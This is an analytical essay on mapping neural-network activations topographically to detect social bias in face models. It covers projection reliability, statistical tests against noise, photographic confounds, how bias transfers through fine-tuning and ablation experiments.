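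The Magdeburg group tried arranging units during training before it developed its layouts for finished networks. Krug and Stober (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, trained a speech recogniser with 256 filters on a 16 by 16 grid in some layers and 2,048 on a 64 by 32 grid in others. A term added to the training loss compared each filter with the others in its 3 by 3 neighbourhood by cosine similarity, giving nearer ones more weight. The paper describes this as minimising cosine similarity, which would make neighbours different, so the intended measure is probably cosine distance.

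Krug and Stober had hoped the activations would change smoothly across the grid, but they did not, and the researchers had to average them over 3 by 3 windows to get a readable picture. Features were still scattered over several regions. The sound /t/, for example, strongly activated many parts of the grid. The researchers also took the region that responded most to a sound and generated the input that activated it most strongly. That input showed no pattern typical of the sound.

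Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Improved Robustness and Functional Localization in Topographic CNNs Through Weight Similarity*, distinguish between local and global terms, a difference that may explain the scattering. A local term compares only neighbouring units, so it doesn't penalise two distant patches of similar units. A global term also penalises similar units for being far apart, which discourages separate patches. Krug and Stober's term was local, and they suggested adding a global one in future.

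They also suggested comparing activations instead of filter weights, but Truong and Hasson's results cast doubt on this. They trained small image classifiers with 121 units on an 11 by 11 grid, using local terms of both kinds. When the terms compared weights, units with similar activations ended up closer together than when the terms compared activations, and the networks were more resistant to noise. The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, and the grid was a fully connected layer, so the result may not apply to the filters of a speech recogniser.

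Recent work has extended topographic training to larger networks. Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, give each unit a cell on a grid and treat each of its incoming weights as one layer of a stack of pictures. If $C_i$ is the picture formed by the $i$-th weight of every unit, $C'_i$ is a blurred copy of it and $N$ is the number of weights per unit, the added term is

$$L_{\text{topo}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(C_i,C'_i)$$

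Blurring hardly alters a smooth picture, so the cosine between the original and the blurred copy is close to 1 and the loss is low. A picture in which 1 and −1 alternate blurs to almost nothing and no longer resembles the original. Training therefore favours weights that change gradually from one unit to the next.

In a ResNet18 trained this way, face-selective units lay near body-selective units and apart from scene-selective units. The researchers note a similar arrangement in the human visual cortex.

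### What topographic training changes

Ordering the units lowers accuracy. Deb and colleagues report that their network scored 3% below an ordinary ResNet18, while TDANN, an earlier topographic network, scored 6% below its own baseline. With the strongest setting, the drop was 25%. A ResNet50 with mild topographic training performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet18, so the training reduced accuracy roughly as much as using the smaller network would. Language models can lose performance too. *TopoLM* (2024) reports a loss on unseen text of 3.075 with topographic training and 2.966 without it, where lower is better. Krug and Stober call the effect on their speech recogniser negligible but give no figures.

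In return, the regions on the grid may correspond more closely to working parts of the network. Ranka, Pandere and Dsouza tested vision transformers trained on 100 ImageNet categories in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine learning conference ICML. They used activation patching, which copies selected activations from one run of a network into another to see how far those activations alone determine the output. By this measure, clusters of neighbouring units were 2.79 times as causally sufficient as random sets of the same size.

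Random sets are a weak comparison because a set of similar units might outperform them even in an ordinary network. But the advantage grew steadily with the strength of the topographic term, which suggests that the training contributed to it. Single units were no easier to interpret than before, so topographic training can gather related units into one region while each remains polysemantic.

This training cannot map a finished model without changing it, because the added term works by altering the weights. Deb and colleagues found that activations varied along fewer independent directions as the topographic organisation became stronger. Rearranging units after training leaves the network's representations unchanged, which Deb and colleagues regard as a drawback but which is an advantage for someone checking a particular classifier for bias. A retrained network may have different biases,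 so its map would be poor evidence about the original.

Topographic training is more promising for developers who are building a new network and want to inspect it later. The TopoNets experiments examine accuracy, efficiency and similarity to the brain, but not social bias. A natural first study would show FairFace photographs to networks trained with different values of $\tau$ and compare the activity on their grids for each demographic group. The aim would be to see whether topographic training changes the differences between groups.

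Deb and colleagues' way of colouring their maps would also help with small groups. Instead of a difference between averages, they show a t-value, which divides the difference by its statistical uncertainty:

$$t=\frac{\mu_c-\mu_o}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2/N_c+\sigma_o^2/N_o}}$$

Here $\mu$, $\sigma$ and $N$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of responses for the chosen category $c$ and for the others $o$. Suppose a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and the means of two groups differ by 0.2. With 500 images in each group, $t$ is 3.2. If one group has only 106 images, as FairFace's validation set probably does for people over 70, $t$ falls to 1.9 and the colour fades. With 5,000 images in each group, the same difference gives a $t$ of 10. The colour therefore reflects how certain a difference is, and readers need the group averages to judge its size.

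## Checking that the map is faithful to the activations

A topographic activation map can mislead because of the projection, the fitting of the layout, chance, averaging or the photographs themselves. Each problem needs its own check. For example, repeating the layout cannot reveal that one group's photographs are darker than another's.

### What UMAP and t-SNE preserve

UMAP and t-SNE are designed to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it on the plane, but they preserve longer distances much less strictly. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, compared earlier evaluations and concluded that both methods are suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how far apart clusters are, how dense they are or how well they separate. PCA and multidimensional scaling are better for those judgements.

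Jeon and colleagues also reviewed 136 papers on visual analysis. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, often for tasks to which the methods are not suited. 44% of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The researchers also interviewed 12 practitioners, three of whom used UMAP because they feared reviewers would criticise anything else.

One theoretical result shows how much information about distance can disappear. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that even a perfectly clustered t-SNE picture does not reveal how strongly the data are clustered. t-SNE first turns the distance $d_{ij}$ between two points into a probability:

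$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point $i$. Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and each term of the sum by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 100 to both gives distances of 10.05 and 10.44. Points are now almost as far apart within a cluster as between clusters, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same pictures as before.

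UMAP has a similar limitation. It subtracts each point's distance to its nearest neighbour before calculating the strength of the links, so adding a constant to all the distances doesn't change the links. Two neat regions on a topographic map may therefore contain units with only slightly different profiles. The colour bar is the best guide to how different they are, because the colours come from the profile values, not the projection.

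The border between two regions is the least reliable part of a layout. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, moved a point in small steps along the line between the centres of two overlapping clusters. On the t-SNE plane, the point jumped from one cluster to the other between 47% and 48% of the way. In another experiment, they mapped the activations of a ResNet18 trained on ten kinds of object and added photographs of textures, some of which landed inside the tight clusters for deer, trucks and cars. A unit that resembles none of its neighbours could likewise land inside a coherent region.

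Liu and colleagues find such points by shifting each data point moderately and measuring how far its position on the plane moves. For a map of units, a sensible shift would be about as large as the sampling noise in the unit's profile. Units that move far across the map after such a small shift have no reliable position.

### Repeating the layout with new images

UMAP and t-SNE use random numbers, so two runs on the same data can differ. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) compares repeated UMAP runs on 31 datasets, using the same settings throughout. The runs varied much more on some datasets than on others. For one set of points arranged in circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run.

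Stable layouts can also be wrong. The same study ran UMAP 1,000 times on points from a single round cloud with no clusters. The layouts were almost identical, and all of them showed false dense and sparse areas because UMAP had fitted the accidental gaps in that sample. Changing the random seed cannot expose this error, so the study recommends changing the data before each run by adding a little noise or leaving some of it out.

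The natural way to change the data for a map of units is to draw new images for each group and recompute the profiles. Researchers can then make, say, 50 layouts and count how often two neighbours on the original map are also neighbours on the others. They could also align the layouts by rotation and reflection, then take each unit's median position, as the ensemble study does for its data points, before applying the spreading step.

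The map also depends on its settings. UMAP uses 15 neighbours by default, which is 12% of a layer with 128 units but only 0.4% of one with 4,096. The same setting therefore gives a much more local view of a wide layer than of a narrow one. Jeon and colleagues found that almost none of the studies they examined reported their settings or seeds, which are needed to reproduce a layout exactly.

A project to sequence the genomes of a million people in the United States published a UMAP picture coloured by self-reported race. Critics objected that its apparently distinct clusters falsely implied that race is biologically determined. According to the ensemble study, UMAP had created the sharp separation between the clusters.

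### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two standard measures test whether a layout keeps neighbours together. Trustworthiness is high if units that are neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the data, and continuity is high if neighbours in the data are also neighbours on the map. *Self-motion as a structural prior* (2025) compares trustworthiness to precision, because false neighbours reduce it, and continuity to recall, because missing neighbours reduce it.

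To calculate trustworthiness for neighbourhoods of size $k$, first find each unit's false neighbours, meaning units among its $k$ nearest on the map but not in the data. Then rank them by how close they are in the data, where the closest of all units has rank 1. The penalty for a false neighbour is its rank minus $k$, so one that is really far away costs more than one that only just misses the neighbourhood. If $S$ is the sum of all the penalties in a layer of $N$ units, and $k$ is less than half of $N$, then

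$$T=1-\frac{S}{S_{\max}}\qquad\qquad S_{\max}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,kN\,(2N-3k-1)$$

Here $S_{\max}$ is the largest sum possible. Continuity uses the same formula with the map and the data exchanged.

In a layer of 128 units with neighbourhoods of 10, if every unit has one false neighbour that really ranks 60th, $S$ is 128 × 50 = 6,400 out of a possible 144,000, and trustworthiness is 0.96. With three such neighbours per unit, it is 0.87. A random layout scores about 0.52, so a score of 0.6 would be very poor. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) stresses that small neighbourhoods need to be trustworthy above all, which is a reason to report the score for several small values of $k$.

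Low trustworthiness tends to appear as specks of the wrong colour within a region. Low continuity tends to split one set of similar units into several patches. But an accurate map of complicated data can also have specks and patches, so readers need the scores to tell whether the map is faithful.

None of the Magdeburg group's five measures of visual quality compares the map with the activations, so these two scores would add new information. Researchers should calculate them twice, first for the UMAP projection and again after the spreading step. Any drop would show how much accuracy the map loses when it is made round and even. Both calculations should use the same distance measure and profile values as the layout did. For a convolutional layer, those values are the full grids, not their averages.

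### What the layout cannot change

Projection errors do less damage here than in most uses of UMAP because all groups share one layout. Even shuffling all the units across the disc would preserve every difference in colour between the groups.

The layout determines the shape and number of the regions. Suppose 60 of 512 units are clearly red for one group. Depending on the layout, they might form one large region, five small ones or scattered dots that the interpolation partly blurs away. A reader could easily think the large region shows a stronger response, although the activations are the same in all three cases.

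Many claims about groups can be checked without a map. The number of units with activation above a chosen threshold shows how widespread a response is, and the cosine similarity of two groups' activation profiles shows how alike the groups are. Only a claim about a region, such as "these units form one set", depends on the layout.

### Regions that appear in noise

The Magdeburg method fits the layout to the same group averages that it then displays in colour. The layout puts units together if they have similar colours across the groups, so finding patches of similar colour is partly circular.

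Maps can look organised even when the groups of images do not really differ. If seven groups are drawn at random from one collection of photographs, their average activations differ only by chance. Suppose a layer has 512 units that vary independently, and each unit is sorted by the group for which it has its highest value. This gives seven blocks of about 73 units, each reddish on one group's map. Within its block, a group's values lie on average 1.35 standard errors above the mean, because that is the expected highest of seven random values. (A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average.) With new images for the same blocks, the average falls to zero.

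UMAP does not sort units in this way, but it uses the same accidental similarities. A split-half layout removes the circularity:

1. Divide each group's images at random into halves A and B. Keep copies of a photograph, and different photographs of the same person, in the same half.
2. Compute the activation profiles separately for each half.
3. Fit the layout to the profiles from half A.
4. Colour that layout once with half A and once with half B, on the same colour scale.
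5. Swap the halves and repeat.

A region that depends on noise in half A breaks up or fades in half B. But a smooth region in half B is not enough to confirm a group difference, because real units are correlated. For instance, many units may respond to bright images, and if a random group happens to contain more bright photographs, they all turn slightly red. The layout may correctly place these units side by side in both halves, while their colour changes from red in one half to blue in the other. The same regions must therefore also have the same colours in both halves.

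Correlating a group's profile in half A with its profile in half B, across all units, summarises this comparison in one number and does not require a layout. The correlation is near 1 if the group's pattern repeats, and it averages zero for random groups.

FairFace has separate training and validation sets, so researchers could fit the layout to one and colour it with the other. The roughly 11,000 validation images are enough for maps of race or gender alone, but too few for the 126 combined groups, the smallest of which would probably have about three images.

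Splitting the images into halves also makes it safe to choose a region by eye. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use projections both to discover patterns and to confirm them, which can lead to spurious interpretations. A reader could instead pick a red region on the map of half A, list its units and test their average activation in half B. This tests a single hypothesis on images that were not used to choose it.

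### How noise depends on group size

If a unit's activation has standard deviation $\sigma$ across the images in a group, the standard error of its average over $n$ independent images is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many images. In the 2025 study by Krug and Stober, the largest groups had 640 images and the smallest had 22. Since $\sqrt{640/22}$ is about 5.4, chance errors in the smallest group's average are typically about 5.4 times as large as those in the largest groups' averages, for the same $\sigma$.

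The over-70 band has 842 images in 14 groups, or about 60 per group, so its groups are on average about 3.3 times as noisy as a full group of 640. Merging the groups reduces the noise in every age band, so it doesn't remove this difference. The merged over-70 map is still about 3.3 times as noisy as the merged map of a band with 14 full groups, or 8,960 images.

Noise makes colours stronger on average, since it adds to the spread of a group's values around zero. If the true differences have a typical size of $s$ across the units, the observed values have a typical size of about $\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/n}$. The expected correlation between the two halves of a group is roughly $s^2/(s^2+2\sigma^2/n)$. The table assumes a $\sigma$ of 1 and the same true difference, 0.1, for every group:

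| Images in the group | Standard error | Typical size of observed values | Expected split-half correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| 60 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The group of 22 images would look more than twice as strongly coloured as the group of 640, although the network distinguishes both equally well from the average. The strongest single units are even more misleading. Among 512 independent units with no true difference, the most extreme is typically about 3.2 standard errors from zero, which is 0.68 for 22 images and 0.13 for 640.

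This matters for the main finding of the 2025 study, that activations differ most for people over 70 and children up to two. The over-70 groups are small, and the published probe errors imply that some of the infant groups are too. The probe misclassified 4.00% of Middle Eastern girls aged 0–2 as boys. A group with at least 128 images would have supplied 115 for training, and no whole number of errors out of 115 gives 4.00%, which implies that this group had fewer than 128 images. The same reasoning applies to Southeast Asian girls of that age, whose error rate was 2.94%.

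Noise probably does not explain the whole result, because it would not produce the gradual change with age. To measure how much noise contributes to the contrast, researchers could draw the same number of images from every group, for example 22, make the maps, and repeat this many times. If the over-70 groups still have the strongest colours on average, group size is not the reason.

### A permutation test with matched groups

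Krug compared the real groups with random ones by eye and by a legibility score. A permutation test turns that comparison into a probability. To test whether a layer responds differently to the seven race labels, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a number that measures the difference, such as the sum of the squared profile values over all units and groups.
2. Calculate it for the real labels.
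3. Shuffle the race labels among the images, keeping the number of images with each label the same.
4. Recompute the profiles and the number.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.

If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a number at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

A small p-value means random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones. Because shuffling preserves the group sizes, the test compares a group of 22 with random groups of 22. The test also requires little computation, because the network processes each image only once and each shuffle only averages the stored activations over new groups.

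The race groups may differ in their mix of ages and genders, and age has a strong effect on activations. To avoid mistaking that effect for an effect of race, researchers can shuffle the race labels only among images with the same age band and gender. If several photographs show the same person, researchers should shuffle their labels as a block.

This test shows whether the groups differ somewhere in the layer. Finding which units differ requires testing each one, and running many tests produces many false alarms. With a threshold of 5%, a single comparison across a layer of 512 units would produce about 26 false alarms even if the groups did not differ. Testing every unit for each of the 126 combined groups would produce about 3,200.

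The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 512 units, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/512, or about 0.0001. A p-value that small requires at least 10,239 shuffles.

When units are correlated, a better method is to record the largest difference in the whole layer after each shuffle. The value that only 5% of these maxima exceed becomes the threshold for every unit. If the groups do not differ, the chance of one or more false alarms in the layer is then about 5%. Using t-values instead of raw differences keeps a few units with naturally large activations from setting the threshold for the rest.

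The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and suits cases where a list of promising units matters more than certainty about each one. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the units on the list, for example to 5%. The map could then show units not on the list in grey. Readers would see which parts of the pattern exceed chance, but they would still need the group averages to judge how large the differences are.

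### Differences that averages conceal

A unit is white on a group's map when the group's average activation equals the overall mean, even if individual images activate the unit very differently. Suppose the overall mean is 3. The unit is white if every image in the group activates it at 3, but also if half of the images activate it at 1 and the other half at 5. In the second case, the network separates the group into two parts, and the average doesn't show this.

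The standard deviation within the group distinguishes the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. It would help to add a second map with the same layout that colours each unit by the group's standard deviation minus the average standard deviation of all groups. Where this second map is strongly red, researchers should plot the individual activations and look at photographs from both ends of the range.

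This would help explain why White and Middle Eastern faces have no clear pattern in VGG16's fifth pooling layer. If the network represents them more individually, as Krug suggests, their activations should vary more than those of other groups. If they don't, the averages for these two groups more likely lie close to the overall mean.

Small groups also make the standard deviation less reliable. For roughly bell-shaped data, its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 3% for 500 images and 15% for 22. The error is larger for the many units that are inactive for most images and very active for a few.

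A strong colour can also mark a difference that is small compared with the spread within groups. For example, if two equally large groups have averages that differ by 0.2 and each has a standard deviation of 1, the group label accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the unit's activation. If the activations in each group follow a bell curve, a random image from the higher group activates the unit more than a random image from the lower group 56% of the time, compared with 50% for identical groups. With enough images, this difference would still be highly significant in a permutation test. Many such units together can separate the groups much better than one can, so the groups may differ greatly across the layer even if they differ only slightly in each unit.

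### Differences between the photographs

A map can pass every check so far even when the network is responding to something other than the people in the photographs. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 for outdoor photographs and 1 for indoor ones, whoever is in them. If 70% of group A's photographs and 40% of group B's are outdoors, the averages are 2.4 and 1.8. The difference of 0.6 will remain under a new layout and pass both a split-half test and a permutation test, because it is a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

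Kärkkäinen and Joo balanced FairFace in a way that linked race labels to countries, and photographs from different countries may differ in lighting, clothing, surroundings or cameras. Age labels may also be linked to differences between photographs, for example if people photograph infants from closer up or when the infants are lying down. Krug and Stober do not report measurements of lighting, pose or background, so it is unknown how strongly these factors affect the Magdeburg maps.

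Some of the cues they propose for gender, such as hairstyles and make-up, are not part of facial anatomy either. Whether these cues count as confounds depends on the question. They do for someone studying how a network responds to facial anatomy, but for a developer whose system will process similar photographs, they are one way the system could treat women and men differently. A difference in background could also matter to that developer, but it would disappear if the system only received passport photographs.

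The quickest check is to cover every face with the same grey oval, run the images through the network again and colour the original layout with the new activations, using the original scale. If a group's pattern remains, the surroundings can produce it without the face. The reverse test keeps the face and replaces everything else with grey. Both tests are imperfect because a grey patch is an unusual input and may change how the network responds to the rest of the image.

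Matching keeps the photographs natural. Researchers measure properties such as brightness, sharpness, head angle, face size and country, then pair each image from one group with a similar image from the other and discard the rest. In the outdoor example, the difference disappears when half of each group's sampled photographs are outdoors, because both groups then average 2.0. A difference that remains after matching is more likely to come from the people in the photographs. But matching can only remove differences that researchers have measured, and discarding images leaves the smallest groups with too few.

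Edited photographs allow a more direct experiment. An image editor or generative model could change the apparent age of a face while preserving the pose, light and background. Researchers would then subtract the activations for each original from those for its edited version, which also reduces noise. If activations have a standard deviation of 1 and those for the two versions have a correlation of 0.9, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 1.41 for two unrelated photographs, so a tenth as many pairs would give the same precision.

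The editing can introduce confounds. Software that makes a face look older may also add glasses, blur the skin or leave faint traces across the image, and the network may respond to those changes. As a control, researchers should pass the same photographs through the same software without changing the apparent age. If the control changes the activations as much as the ageing does, the effect can't be attributed to apparent age. Researchers can also edit only the background or lighting. Comparing that effect with the effect of apparent age would show how much of a coloured region could come from the setting.

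## Testing whether a difference in activations biases decisions

A difference in activations can come from the people in the photographs and still not affect any decision. When Krug and colleagues first mapped faces in 2022, they noted that a classifier built on VGG16 could easily learn to make different decisions for White and Black faces, but stressed that it need not. They recommended using the maps to form hypotheses about likely biases and then testing for those biases directly.

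VGG16 makes no decisions about people, so testing for biased decisions requires a second network that uses VGG16's activations for a task involving people, and a count of the second network's errors for each group.

### Loans and personalised medicine

Krug and Stober give the examples of a lender that must ignore race, which needs similar activations for every group, and a system for personalised medicine, which needs distinct ones. This is a sensible guide to what to look for on a map, but neither pattern guarantees the right outcome.

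Suppose a lender approves applicants who activate a certain unit above 4. Everyone in group A activates it at 3, while half of group B activate it at 1 and the other half at 5. Both groups average 3, so they have the same colour on the map, but the lender approves nobody from group A and half of group B.

Even if the activations had exactly the same distribution in both groups, the errors could still differ between them. A lender's rule based only on the activations would approve the same share of each group, say 70 out of 100 applicants. If 90 applicants in group A would repay but only 50 in group B, the lender would reject at least 20 applicants in group A who would have repaid and approve at least 20 in group B who would not.

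In the medical case, distinct activations help only if they reflect something that matters for treatment. A network might separate two groups by hairstyle or lighting, neither of which is a reason to choose a particular drug. Only the results of treatment in each group can show whether the distinction is useful.

### Information that a classifier ignores

A layer can contain information that the rest of the network does not use. A linear probe can therefore extract information from a layer even if the network's decisions do not depend on it.

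Take a final layer that receives the activations of three units. Group A's means are 4, 1 and 2, and group B's are 1, 4 and 2. On the maps, units 1 and 2 have opposite colours for the two groups, and unit 3 is white. Three classifiers use these activations, each with its own weights:

| Classifier | Weights | Mean score of A | Mean score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, 0, 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Y | 1, 0, 2 | 8 | 5 |
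| Z | 1, 1, 2 | 9 | 9 |

The maps are identical for all three classifiers, but only Y gives the groups different average scores. X does not use the two units that differ, and in Z their effects cancel.

If $d$ is the list of differences between two groups' mean activations and $w$ is the list of weights used to compute a score from those activations, the groups' mean scores differ by $w^{\top}d$, which can be zero even when $d$ is large. VGG16's last hidden layer has 4,096 units and feeds 1,000 output scores, so activations can change in at least 3,096 independent directions without affecting any score. Part of a group difference could lie in those directions. A difference in an earlier layer can also disappear in the layers that follow.

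But a developer who replaces the final layer trains new weights, which may use what the old ones ignored.

### Whether bias survives fine-tuning

Developers adapt a pretrained network to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on data for that task. They can freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer, or retrain every layer.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why a bias might survive. For an input $x$ with label $y$, which is 0 or 1, a training step changes the weights in proportion to

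$$(\sigma(w^{\top}x)-y)\,x$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. If one entry of $x$ is zero for every image in the fine-tuning data, the weight on that entry never changes. A classifier that has learned to rely on a cue will therefore keep relying on it if the cue never appears in that data.

To test this in deep networks, the researchers added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and trained a ResNet18 on the result. They then fine-tuned it on various datasets without the square and measured how often adding the square turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The square caused more errors in this network than in networks pretrained without it. The effect was weaker when the researchers retrained every layer, and in that setting most other architectures were less affected than ResNet18. When they also scattered squares at random over the new training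 images, retraining every layer removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not.

Salman and colleagues found a similar effect with faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They pretrained a network to distinguish old from young faces on 10,000 images, in which men made up 80% of the old faces and 20% of the young ones. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, with 2,500 for each combination of age and gender. The network still relied on gender more than one pretrained on balanced faces did, whether they froze its layers or retrained them all.

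The researchers' last experiment used ordinary ImageNet pretraining, as the Magdeburg studies do. They drew a chain-link pattern or a yellow circle over test images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, none of which is for fences or tennis balls. These additions shifted the answers of networks pretrained on ImageNet towards particular categories, but did not do so for networks trained only on CIFAR-10. This shows that cues learned from ImageNet can survive fine-tuning, although these cues are patterns on objects and not features of people.

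Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They pretrained one ResNet50 to recognise gender and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned every layer of each network on 1,024 CelebA images to detect one of 11 other attributes. They measured bias as the difference between the false-positive rates for women and men, where the false-positive rate is the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it.

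Pretraining on gender gave a larger difference than all three alternatives for only 4 of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes. Pretraining on gender mattered more when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the new data and harder to recognise than gender. The choice of pretraining stopped mattering at around 512 fine-tuning images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

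Changing the fine-tuning data reduced the bias further. In one test, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. The researchers kept the test images the same but varied that share in the 1,024 fine-tuning images, using MoCo, a network pretrained without labels:

| Women among training faces with eye bags | AUC | False-positive rate of women minus that of men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
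| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Collecting new images costs money, so they also tried weighting existing images differently in training. That helped less, and at 40% the difference was still −0.17.

The two studies differ on whether balanced data are enough to remove bias. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that bias persisted in the earlier work because the researchers froze layers. This explanation fits the results for the yellow squares but not for the faces, where the network still relied on gender after every layer was retrained on balanced data. Another possible reason is that the face network's task was the same before and after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may have changed its features less. Varying only the pretraining task would test this explanation.

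The number of fine-tuning images cannot be the only factor. CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images did not remove the fence and tennis ball cues, probably because few of the images contradict those cues. For a network that links age with gender, the useful images would be those of old women and young men.

More recently, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found no clear transfer of bias. In *From Global to Local*, they chose ten CLIP models with similar overall accuracy but different levels of social bias. They connected each one to the same language model and trained only the connection, so that the system could describe images and answer questions about them. None of their 28 comparisons between bias in the CLIP models and bias in the finished systems was statistically significant. The strongest had a rank correlation of 0.61 (p = 0.06).

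Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the shared language model, which made the systems more alike. The average similarity between their representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 with training. But with only ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. A correlation also measures only whether the more biased models stay more biased, so it could be zero even if all ten passed on the same bias.

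There is still little evidence on images. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that biases tend to carry over into fine-tuned models, but notes that most of the research concerns language. None of these experiments used topographic maps, so it is also unknown whether a larger difference on a map predicts a larger bias after fine-tuning.

### Switching units off

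To find out whether a coloured region affects decisions, researchers can switch off its units in the fine-tuned classifier and look for a change in its errors:

1. Choose a region that differs between two groups and list its units.
2. Find out what the units detect by viewing the photographs that activate them most, or synthetic images made for the purpose.
3. Measure the classifier's error rate for each group on new images.
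4. Fix each unit in the region at its average activation over all images, and measure the error rates again.
5. Repeat step 4 with many random sets of equally many units from the same layer.

Krug and colleagues planned to automate the first two steps, but they did not switch off units in their face experiments. Fixing a unit at its average removes the information it carries about individual images. Setting it to zero would also change the overall level of the signal reaching the next layer.

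Suppose the error rates of two groups differ by 8 percentage points, and switching off a region of 40 units reduces the gap to 5 points. If 1,000 random sets of 40 units all leave the gap between 7 and 9 points, the region contributes to the gap. If many random sets also reduce it to 5, the region has no more effect than those sets do. The random units should be about as active as those in the region, because switching off units that are nearly always inactive changes little.

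The comparison matters because removing part of a network sometimes improves it. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) switched off each of the 144 attention heads in a CLIP model, one at a time. Switching off some heads improved the model's ability to retrieve matching images and texts by up to 1.2%. Someone who expected one of those heads to be harmful could have mistaken the improvement for proof that it was.

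Researchers also need to report each group's error rate, because a gap can shrink when the network gets worse on the group it performed better on. Switching off a unit can even create a gap. In classifier Z above, fixing unit 1 at its overall mean of 2.5 changes the average scores from 9 for both groups to 7.5 for A and 10.5 for B.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, approached the problem from the other end. Instead of starting with activations, they looked for the filters that most affect a network's performance. They let $V(S)$ be the performance when only the filters in set $S$ are switched on, and gave each of the $n$ filters the score

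$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ that leaves out filter $i$. The score is the filter's average contribution when it joins sets of every size. Suppose accuracy is 50% with neither of two filters and 80% with either or both. Removing just one leaves accuracy at 80%, which would suggest that neither matters. The formula gives each a score of 15 percentage points, because each adds 30 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second. Large networks have too many possible sets to check, so the researchers estimated the scores from random samples.

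They applied the method to SqueezeNet, a small network with 2,976 filters, after training it on CelebA to recognise gender. They measured performance as accuracy on the face benchmark from *Gender Shades*, which represents Black and White women and men equally. Switching off the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell only slightly.

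Because the method selects filters by their effect on this benchmark, the gain could be smaller on other faces. Ghorbani and Zou did not report a comparison with random filters for this test. They did report one for ordinary accuracy on ImageNet, where switching off the 20 most important filters of InceptionV3 reduced accuracy from 74% to 8%, while switching off 20 random ones made no difference. A useful next step would be to mark the filters with the most negative scores on the topographic map. If they are no more common in strongly coloured regions than elsewhere, the colours are a poor guide to what causes the errors.

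### Removing misleading cues from vision transformers

Newer work often switches off features instead of units, since one unit can respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses sparse autoencoders to break each layer's activations into features. It then estimates how strongly each feature affects features in the next layer and, through them, the classifier's answer. For the category "freight car", it traces the answer back to features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Graffiti is common on the freight cars in ImageNet but does not make something a freight car.

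For seven categories with known misleading cues, Kim and colleagues used a single image to find the cue's feature and switched it off. They then tested how well the network distinguished images of the category from images with only the cue. The AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, an existing method that analyses all the training images in a category, reached an AUC of 0.917. These results are good evidence that the network used the cues, but they concern objects. A social attribute such as age may involve many more features.

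Sometimes switching off a suspicious component has no clear effect. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and found an attention head that focused on text in the corner of 123 of 200 chest X-rays. When they painted over the corner with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs in those images rose by about half. After they retrained every layer on X-rays, the head still focused on the corner in 121 of the 123 images.

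They then switched off this head in a network that others had fine-tuned to diagnose chest conditions. The diagnosis changed for 4.9% of the 123 images with text and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads with narrowly focused attention raised these figures to 9.8% and 11.7%. The heads therefore showed no sign of mattering more for images with text.

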